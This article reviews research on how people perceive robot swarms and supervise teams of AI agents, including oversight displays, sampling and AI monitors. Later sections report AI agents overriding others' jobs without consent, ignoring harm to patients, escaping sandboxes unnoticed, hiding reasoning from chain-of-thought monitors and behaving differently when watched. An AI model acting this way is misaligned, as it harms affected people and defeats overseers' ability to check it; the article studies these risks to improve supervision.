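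Imran and colleagues conclude that finding more meaning in a swarm does not necessarily mean liking it more. This is plausible, and the better evidence for it is the open answers about the human-scale robots, in which people found plenty of meaning, some of it threatening. The ratings give it little support, because the tabletop robots scored highest for both meaning and sympathy.

### One being or many

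The audience sometimes compared the robots to a single animal and sometimes to a crowd. In *Collective expression*, St-Onge, Levillain and colleagues (2019) ask whether the same swarm would seem more nervous, shy or aggressive to someone who saw it as one being than to someone who saw several robots. They expected that people could attribute traits to a swarm only if they saw it as a single entity.

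One study tested this idea indirectly. Twenty-seven people with dance experience watched six tabletop robots visit the same points in eight different ways. The robots were close together or far apart, stayed in a group or scattered, and set off together or followed a leader. The participants rated the swarm's cohesion (whether it seemed a stable, connected group) and its expressivity.

Scattering cut the odds of a higher cohesion rating to about a third (odds ratio 0.32, interval 0.19–0.53) but had no significant effect on expressivity. Following a leader raised the odds of a higher expressivity rating (odds ratio 1.65, interval 1.01–2.68) without significantly changing cohesion. The evidence for this effect on expressivity is weak because the interval almost includes 1, which would mean no effect.

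If it holds up, a swarm can become more expressive without looking any more like one being. One robot leading while five hurry after it suggests a relationship between robots, and people can see a chase only if they see at least two parties. So people who see several robots rather than one being may just see different traits. The experiment can't settle this, because participants weren't asked whether they saw one being or several, or which traits they saw in each sequence.

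A direct test would show everyone the same clip, after telling half of them that the robots were parts of one machine and the other half that they were six separate machines. Both groups would then rate the swarm's traits. Seeing the robots as one being could also affect trust, because people might then treat a single robot's failure as the failure of the whole, which would produce system-wide trust. A student thesis, *Shared Learning Effects in Evaluations of Machine Teammates* (2024), tried a related manipulation in which robot teammates shared what they learned. It found no significant effect on whether people saw the robots as a unit, on trust, or on how much of a mind people attributed to the robots.

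In a second experiment, St-Onge and colleagues asked three choreographers to express six emotions with the robots. Forty-one people watched videos of the results online and rated how strongly each video evoked each emotion. The table shows which emotion got the highest rating, with ties divided among the tied emotions.

| Intended emotion | Movement | Intended emotion rated highest | Most common result |
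|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Gathering quickly | 36% | Fear |
| Happiness | Circling | 31% | Happiness |
| Surprise | Spreading out evenly and fast | 19% | Happiness (32%) |
| Sadness | Flocking slowly | 17% | Fear and happiness (21% each) |
| Disgust | Forming a C and then its mirror image | 16% | Fear, happiness and surprise (19% each) |
| Anger | Moving fast and at random | 14% | Fear (21%) |

Random guessing would be correct 17% of the time, so people recognised only fear and happiness much better than chance. Even these percentages overstate how clearly people saw each emotion, because an emotion could rank first with a low rating, and the best average scores were only about two on a seven-point scale. People who call a swarm angry or afraid may be choosing the closest word they can find, especially when a questionnaire supplies it.

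### Reactions to the number of robots

People can react strongly to a group without attributing any intention to it. Podevijn and colleagues had 24 people watch one real robot, then three, then 24, while recording their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with stress or excitement. Both their physical reactions and the feelings they reported were stronger with more robots.

The order of the sessions makes this hard to interpret. According to *Group size*, the Brussels laboratory IRIDIA's guide to repeating the experiment, each session lasted 45 seconds, and the robots from one session kept moving until the next. In the last session, 21 robots came out of hiding at once. People may have reacted to the robots' sudden arrival as much as to their number.

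In *From One to Many*, Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by varying the number of moving robots in random order. Eighteen people each completed 24 trials in which they had to stop small wheeled robots from wandering out of an arena. Fifteen robots were always present, and the number moving ranged from 1 to 15.

When more robots were moving, people reported greater arousal (excitement or alertness) and found the task harder, but not significantly more or less pleasant. With one robot, time seemed to pass more slowly and people were less absorbed in the task than with several. Increasing the number from three to 15 made no clear difference to either effect.

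In this task, more robots also meant more work. The only control was a button that made every moving robot spin and change direction, so pressing it to save one robot could send another towards the edge. The effort of keeping up may have caused the greater arousal. Podevijn and colleagues' participants only watched, so effort cannot explain their reactions. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that larger groups are more arousing.

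Arousal is not the same as fear, though, and neither study measured what people thought the robots wanted. In Montréal, people found the largest swarm the least hostile, so large numbers alone don't make a swarm seem threatening.

People's reactions also depend on whether the robots are real. *Investigating the effect of the reality gap on the human psychophysiological state* (Podevijn, 2016) compared 28 people's reactions to 20 real robots, 20 simulated in virtual reality, and 20 simulated on a computer screen. The "reality gap" is the difference between simulated and real robots. Participants saw the three groups in random order, and the robots only drove around and avoided obstacles. The real robots provoked the strongest reactions, so experiments with simulated swarms may underestimate how strongly people react to real ones.

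### A mistake or a useful shorthand

On one view, it is a mistake to say that a swarm wants something. The ring of five robots described earlier settles on a heading of 60 degrees without having that heading as a goal. Someone who thinks it is a goal may expect the swarm to act like a creature pursuing it, for example by returning to its course after a disturbance.

On the other view, such talk is a tool for prediction, and its value depends on how accurate the predictions are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, then checks whether it behaves as those would lead one to expect. "They are trying to stay together" is easier to use than the robots' actual rules, and may be accurate enough. The student who felt followed but saw no meaning in the drones' flight may have been using "follow" in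 this loose way.

Both views can be right about the same swarm. For example, a gust of wind might turn some of the five robots after they have settled on 60 degrees, and the robots might then go back to averaging their headings with their neighbours'.

| | All five robots turned to 90 degrees | Only robot C turned to 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from "they want to head for 60 degrees" | They return to 60 | They return to 60 |
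| Prediction from "they want to stay together" | They stay aligned | They align again |
| What they do | Stay at 90 | Align at 66 |

Averaging preserves the overall mean, which is 90 in the first case and (4 × 60 + 90) / 5 = 66 in the second. The robots never return to 60, so the first attribution is misleading. The second attribution correctly predicts that they will line up, but not in which direction. It also fails if A and C break down, because the remaining robots do nothing to reunite.

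The same method would work with people. Researchers could show everyone the same swarm and randomly give each person one of three descriptions: that the swarm wants to reach a certain heading, that it wants to stay together, or that each robot turns towards its neighbours' average heading. Participants would then predict how the swarm would respond to a new disturbance and say how confident they were. Attributing an intention to the swarm would be useful if it made predictions more accurate than the plain description did, or equally accurate but faster. It would be misleading if it made predictions less accurate, and most dangerous if it also made people more confident.

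The descriptions need to be assigned at random. If people chose their own, those who said "they want to stay together" might predict better just because they had watched more carefully. The swarm also needs to be disturbed, because otherwise people given either description would predict that the robots will keep going as they are.

In a simpler version of the drone experiment, a coin toss before each of ten steps would tell the student to go left or right, and the student would predict which way one particular drone would move. If the drones were flying in rectangles and each of the four directions was equally likely, the drone would match the student's step about 2.5 times in ten. In the X formation, it would match nearly every time. Assuming that the drone follows the student would therefore predict its movement well only in the X formation.

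Even in the second case, the intention belonged to the experimenter who was steering. In Montréal, it belonged partly to the operators, who switched the robots' behaviour during the performances. Spectators who sensed a plan were right, but the plan was the artists'. If an operator had walked away, the robots would have kept repeating their current behaviour or programmed sequence, whatever was happening on stage.

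## How teams of AI agents behave and how people respond to them

Teams of AI agents raise the same question as the Montréal swarms, which is how much of the plan comes from people. An AI agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running code or sending a message, sees the result and chooses the next action. Each running copy of a model is an instance. In a many-instance deployment, copies of one or more models divide up work, exchange messages and use tools, often on a shared set of files.

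Some teams have a coordinator, which may be a person, a program or another instance. It divides the task among the agents and collects the results. In a team without a coordinator, each agent decides what to do from its own instructions, the messages it receives and the shared files. Such a team is closer to a swarm, but its agents can make plans and discuss them, whereas each robot in the five-robot ring senses only its two neighbours.

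### How centrally OpenAI organised 10,000 agents

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. A person reading one message a second, without sleeping, would need about a month to read them all.

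OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups and asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

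Agents within a group could message each other. OpenAI does not say whether the winning group had a lead agent or how it divided the work, so the group itself may have been leaderless, although the overall effort was not.

OpenAI also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to judge the proof by how the agents behaved or how many of them agreed. Few of the jobs people give to agents come with such a check.

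### When a team is less careful than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI agents is as careful about safety as a single agent using the same model. The basic team had a manager, which split each software task into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message each other. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

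In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14 (14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000). Even a perfect program could catch only half of the cases without overspending, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

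In the other task, they wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which most of the popular articles were misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the basic team's safety score was above or below the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
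| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing a single agent, or a team doing a different job, would not have predicted either result.

Missing more sepsis cases also saved money, but the transcripts suggest that many teams didn't choose this trade-off, because they never noticed the harm. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these things less often than single agents. Coders tended to stick to their own part, and some that saw a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term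 from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was only 4 points. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but the mediation analysis has the same weakness as the earlier one on trust in swarms, because the researchers did not manipulate these behaviours. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the number of cases each program had missed, which may have influenced what it recorded, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

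The remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers did control those.

| Change to the basic team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (not significant) |
| A document of safety requirements, written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder as safety lead, with power to change any file | 26.4 |
| Both the document and the safety lead | 31.8 |

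Only the combination reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. It was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, though Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind. Peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

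The basic team had a coordinator to divide up the work, but this was not enough. Making one agent responsible for the whole result and letting it change the others' work helped more. A similar role, an independent ethics lead, also helped Opus 4.1 teams writing consulting proposals. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### One agent for each person or one for everybody

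The agents in those teams shared a task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents acting for different people who needed the same limited resource. They compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had an agent of their own, in 77 scenarios across four settings:

- API key: 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, but their shared budget for AI use cannot cover them all.
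- Merge queue: four programmers each want a bug fix tested and added to shared software before a deadline.
- Clinic: urgent patients need appointments in a full calendar, so the clinic has to move other patients.
- Personal assistant: a group places one food order or makes one booking, and one member has a particular request.

The table gives results for two of the five models. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

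| | Opus 5, one agent for everybody | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everybody | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal assistant setting, the single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents in these teams could message each other. Without messages, the API key teams scored only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without messages (81%) than in matched runs with them (70%), though agents there could still leave information in shared patient notes.

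The teams failed in different ways. With the API key, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide such behavior by some members.

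In the personal assistant setting, the problem was often that the agent placing the order had not read a message. In at least 94% of completed runs, another agent had sent it the request or it already had the request. But the request was in view when the agent ordered in only 47–67% of runs. The agent honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in view and 19–36% of the time when it was not.

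No single remedy worked in every setting. Adding a lead agent helped API key teams of every size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. In the personal assistant setting, letting only a lead place the order fixed 47% of failed Opus 5 runs, about the same as running them again (46%). Blocking any order while the agent had unread messages fixed 73%. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, although the single agent might also have improved with those instructions.

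The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of agents, because a single agent also sees every request in one place and has no rival to negotiate with. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that when agents belonging to different people happen to meet in a shared workspace, there may be nobody to appoint a lead.

### Why agreement among related agents is weak evidence

If many agents give the same answer, a supervisor may feel confident that it is right. How much confidence is justified depends on whether the agents make mistakes independently.

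Suppose each agent is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If three agents answer independently, they will all be right on 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and all wrong on 2.7% (0.3³), so a unanimous answer is right 34.3 / 37.0 = 93% of the time. If the three always agree, their agreement adds no information and the figure stays at 70%. The middle column of the table assumes that a shared influence gives the agents the same answer on half of the questions, still right 70% of the time, and that they answer independently on the rest.

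| Number of agents, all agreeing | Independent | Shared influence on half of questions | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% | 70% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle column, unanimity becomes less convincing as the number of agents grows. A hundred independent agents would almost never all agree on questions this hard, so if they do, a shared influence almost certainly caused the agreement, which makes their answer no better evidence than one agent's.

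One such influence is the model itself. Copies of a model may share a flaw, like the identical drones described earlier. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. So if both models are wrong on 100 questions, someone who accepts any answer they agree on will accept about 60 wrong answers instead of 33.

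Some of that overlap would occur with people too, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But in a larger set of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same company or with the same basic design, which tempting options alone would not explain. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it could make AI less effective at checking other AI. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a system is.

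Shared training data is one likely reason AI models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests it as an explanation for correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the similarity, because the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any data.

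Agents also come to agree by exchanging messages. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), language models conformed to a majority 13.3% of the time when its members were not identified, and 17.4% of the time when labels set AI peers against humans. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that models conformed more as the majority grew. Once agents have read each other's answers, some that agree may only be repeating what they read.

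### How people respond when several AIs agree

People also follow a majority of AIs, whether it is right or wrong. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right in exactly 70% of the test cases. Each person made 50 predictions on one subject: whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want a second meeting. The AIs were simple decision programs trained on the same data, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

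People were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice. Their final answers were right more often with three advisers than with one on income (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but the difference on reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject.

The next table covers panels of three, in cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's.

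| | Switched when a unanimous panel was right | Switched when a split panel was right | Kept own answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | Kept own answer when a split panel was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

People were more willing to accept both good and bad advice when the advisers were unanimous, much as people in Hussein and colleagues' experiment were when a drone swarm was more reliable. That can be sensible if unanimous panels are right more often. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of unanimity, because the researchers did not choose when the advisers would agree, and the advisers may have agreed on easier cases. In a further study with 88 people, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly affect accuracy or reliance.

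Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of AI agents affects how much people change their opinions. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same however many agents gave them. When the agents disagreed with them, people talking to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people talking to one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one, even though people felt more pressure to agree with them. Song and colleagues suggest that so much pressure made some people resist.

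People did not report learning significantly more from several agents than from one. Song and colleagues conclude that people felt social pressure from the group but did not treat its agreement as evidence. With about 30 participants per group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Some of the pressure may also have come from a host agent, which told people that the others agreed. Two participants said this made them feel like an outsider or the odd one out.

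Tsuchiya and Baba call their results a counterexample, because their participants seemed to treat agreement as a sign of being right. The two studies are consistent if people use agreement as evidence mainly when a question has a correct answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 127 people both factual questions and questions of value. Each person chatted with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. On factual questions, people changed their minds fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them throughout. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

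On factual questions, people changed their minds least when one agent opposed them and two supported them. Lee and Lee credit the lone dissenter with slowing people down, but having two agents on their side would also have given people less reason to change. In a third version, the two supporters switched sides one after the other, and people ended up more confident on factual questions than those who faced a lone dissenter.

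When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original view. Some dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. But all three agents ran on the same model and played assigned roles, so the dissenter was no more independent than the others.

Other research on groups of AIs is also mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one study in which adding persuaders alienated people and made them harder to persuade, and another in which several virtual agents could be more effective than one. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people in groups that included AI agents at first resisted phrases that seemed AI-generated, but conformed more as the agents' phrases became closer to the group's usual wording.

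There is much less evidence about people supervising agents at work. The participants in these experiments received advice or joined a conversation, and none was responsible for a team doing a job. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), which comes closer to supervision, 13 volunteers at an industrial research laboratory helped to plan a multi-agent system's work. They rated their trust in language models' answers at 3.6 out of 7 on average, but they did this in a survey before they began planning, and the question was not about teams. Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis teams had no human supervisor, so their experiment cannot show whether a person would have noticed that no agent had tested the finished program.

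## What swarm studies imply for supervising many AI instances

Researchers know little about how people supervise teams of AI agents at work. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, calls the subject underexplored, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Swarm studies could fill part of this gap if the following argument holds:

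1. People who supervise a group judge it by the cues they can see.
2. Those cues can differ from how well the group is performing.
3. Supervisors of AI instances see only part of what the instances do.
4. Their trust in the instances may therefore be poorly calibrated.

### Whether supervisors go by what they can see

The swarm evidence supports this mainly for work whose results are hard to judge, such as searching for hidden targets. Motion seemed to matter less when people could easily see the result, as in the cloakroom. The same limit should apply to AI. A computer check settled whether the Navier–Stokes proof was right, but a supervisor who receives a market forecast from 50 agents has no such check.

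The best direct evidence from AI concerns people checking one agent at a time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its plans, actions and reasons. In the first study, one participant used the agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The trace listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

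In the third study, each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They checked four using the ordinary trace and four using a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
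| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display saved time but did not help people catch more errors. It also seems to have made their confidence less informative. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but this difference disappeared with the new display. The evidence for this failure of calibration is thin, because there were only 11 mistaken acceptances with each display and the confidence interval for the increase almost includes zero.

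People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had been reasonable. A sensible plan is some evidence of good work, as a tidy flock is, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a web page. The display may have made wrong answers more convincing by putting a green tick beside every requirement the agent marked as met, even when the agent was mistaken.

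A display can also make facts easier to find without making good work easier to recognise. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a display for people who run many agents at once. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time. They took 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with an existing one, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. But each question concerned a single agent's record, and participants looked up facts rather than deciding whether to trust a group.

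Showing people everything doesn't solve the problem either. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research finding that long reasoning traces could make people perform worse and misjudge their own performance.

### How much of the work supervisors see

A large team of agents can send far more messages than a person could read, as the Navier–Stokes agents did. A researcher who analysed an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, an online AI library, similarly concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

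Supervisors and AI monitors often read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this text is becoming a less dependable guide. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

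According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in the tests to solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

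In another test, researchers asked models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach and do. An AI monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That is about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

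OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing out their reasoning. Later training can also give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

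Reading an agent's reasoning is still useful. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode. A clean-looking chain of thought from a recent model is weaker evidence of good behaviour than one from an older model, because the recent model can do more of its thinking outside that text.

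### What a sample of records can miss

A supervisor who cannot read every instance's record might read a random sample. If 1% of a very large number of instances are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes no faulty ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

That assumes the supervisor recognises every fault. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed nearly half of the wrong answers, so the table also covers a supervisor who recognises half of the faults.

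| Share of instances that are faulty | Share of faults the reader notices | Chance of finding none in 100 records | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 37% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 61% | 598 |
| 0.1% | All | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | Half | 95% | 5,990 |

A sample with no faults is evidence that faults are uncommon. If 3% of the instances were faulty, a reviewer who missed nothing would find at least one faulty instance in a random sample of 100 records about 95% of the time. But 3% of 10,000 instances is 300, and a single faulty instance with access to a company's payments could do serious harm. Sampling therefore works best for common faults, including a flaw that shows up in every copy of a model.

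An AI monitor could read all the records and pass suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it flags 90% of faulty instances and 2% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 instances, 100 of them faulty, it would flag 90 faulty and 198 sound ones. A person who read those 288 records could catch up to 90 faults, while a random sample of the same size would contain about three. However, the monitor may be a related model with the same blind spots, so the ten faults it missed could be the most important ones.

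Some faults do not appear in any single agent's record. For example, agent A might save a correct table of distances in miles without labelling the units. Agent B might then assume they are kilometres and calculate the wrong delivery times, which agent C sends to a customer in a report. Someone who read only A's or B's record could miss the error, because A's distances are accurate and B's arithmetic is correct.

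A random sample of 100 agents from 10,000 has a 1% chance of including agent A but only about a one in 10,000 chance of including both A and B. To find this kind of fault, a supervisor needs to follow a piece of work from one agent to the next or check the finished report against something outside the team.

### How AI agents differ from simple robots

The retailer that refused to use a swarm wanted to know where each item was and why it was there. Unlike a robot in a simple swarm, an AI agent can answer that, so a team of agents should be easier to question. But the answer comes from the same system the supervisor is trying to judge, and it can be wrong. In the pizza order, for example, the browser contradicted the trace. A supervisor should give the agent's own account less weight than outside evidence, such as the contents of the basket or the result of an independent test.

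Copies of a model also have more in common with each other than most machines do, so one copy's failure may be a good reason to doubt the rest, as in the drone fleet. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that a swarm has no common point of failure because nobody controls it centrally, but shared software or weights can be one.

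One AI instance's failure may be a poor reason to distrust the others. Each instance has its own instructions, messages and files, and the one that failed might have been the only one to read a misleading web page. Supervisors can test this by giving the same material to 20 fresh copies, whereas a drone operator can seldom recreate the gust of wind that brought down a drone. If 18 copies fail in the same way, the flaw is probably in the model or the material, and supervisors can swap the material to find out which. If none fails, the original failure was probably rare or depended on something missing from the rerun.

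AI agents can pursue aims, and this difference from swarm robots weakens the analogy most. The robots in the five-robot ring can look well coordinated while heading the wrong way, but they can't create that impression on purpose. An AI agent can make plans that account for what a supervisor will see. 凤凰网 reports that models in AISI's tests sometimes performed differently when they were being monitored.

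Swarm studies help little with this problem because the robots' appearance misled people only by accident. The studies may therefore underestimate how badly supervisors could misjudge AI agents. How often this happens in ordinary use is unknown, because researchers had told the models in the sandbox tests to escape.

### Displays and message records

A group-level health display would summarise the state of a whole team. Its main support comes by analogy from Roundtree and colleagues' work on swarms, in which people understood more from one icon per swarm than from a view of every drone. For AI, *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes a dashboard for thousands of agents that charts their states and how often people intervene, but supports the proposal only with argument.

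What a display shows could matter more than its format. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, an activity chart would have revealed the large teams in which most agents did nothing. But it might have made the sepsis teams seem to be working well, because their agents were busy writing code that often went untested as a whole. A line reading "finished program tested: no" would have been more useful for those teams. Designers would also have to avoid alarms that prompt constant intervention, in case AI teams, like some flocks, need time to settle.

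Records of messages between agents have more direct support. AISI lists communication between agents as one of four things overseers can examine, along with a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and its actions. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, blocking food orders until the agent had read its messages fixed most failures. This result supports recording which messages an agent has read as well as which it has received.

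Finding the cause of a failure in these records takes people a great deal of effort, according to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which tests language models on the task. The models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half they judged to contain the mistake. According to *DoVer* (2025), the best models at first identified the right step less than 10% of the time. Better instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24%. Current models are much more capable and may do better.

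People can reasonably disagree about where a failure began. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. In the delivery example, that would be A's unlabelled table or B's assumption about the units. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. That would be C's decision to send the report, because any agent could have corrected the times before then. A supervisor who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know about all three steps, not just which agent to blame.

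### Rating the members and the whole separately

A supervisor could rate each AI agent's work separately from the team's result, which the questionnaire that Hamdan and colleagues used for swarms did not do. If eight agents each scored nine out of ten for their contributions but the finished program scored four, the supervisor would know to check how the parts fitted together.

The case for rating the group and its members separately rests on an analogy from research on component-specific trust, and on the argument that a group can fail even when none of its members do. Separate ratings may not work as well as they sound, because the pull-down effect suggests that people might let a poor result lower their ratings of every member. It would help if different people gave the two ratings, or if supervisors rated the members before seeing the result.

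### Testing supervisors with planted errors

People tend to catch a smaller share of a group's errors when the group is usually right, and they may not notice that they are missing more of them. Planting known errors in the group's work would show how many they miss. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study provides direct evidence from AI that known errors can reveal misses even when people feel confident, but it does not show that regular tests would make supervisors more careful.

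An organisation would need many planted errors to judge one supervisor. If the supervisor caught 11 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 77%. With 55 out of 100, the range would narrow to 45% to 65%. The errors would also have to resemble real ones in kind and be rare enough not to make people unusually alert, so reaching 100 would take longer. And someone would have to remove them before another agent acted on them.

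Planted errors should include faults in how instances interact. A supervisor who catches every false statement in a single record might still miss a table that one instance passes to another without units.

### Naming a responsible person

The safety lead succeeded in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis teams, which is direct evidence about AI teams. But the lead was an AI agent, so this result supports naming a responsible person only by analogy. The lead could also change the other agents' work, and a person in that role would probably need similar authority.

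Winfield and colleagues argue for a similar view of swarms. They want a clear line of command, with markings on the robots to show who operates them, and a governance board that includes independent experts and representatives of the people affected. The board could require changes as well as recommend them.

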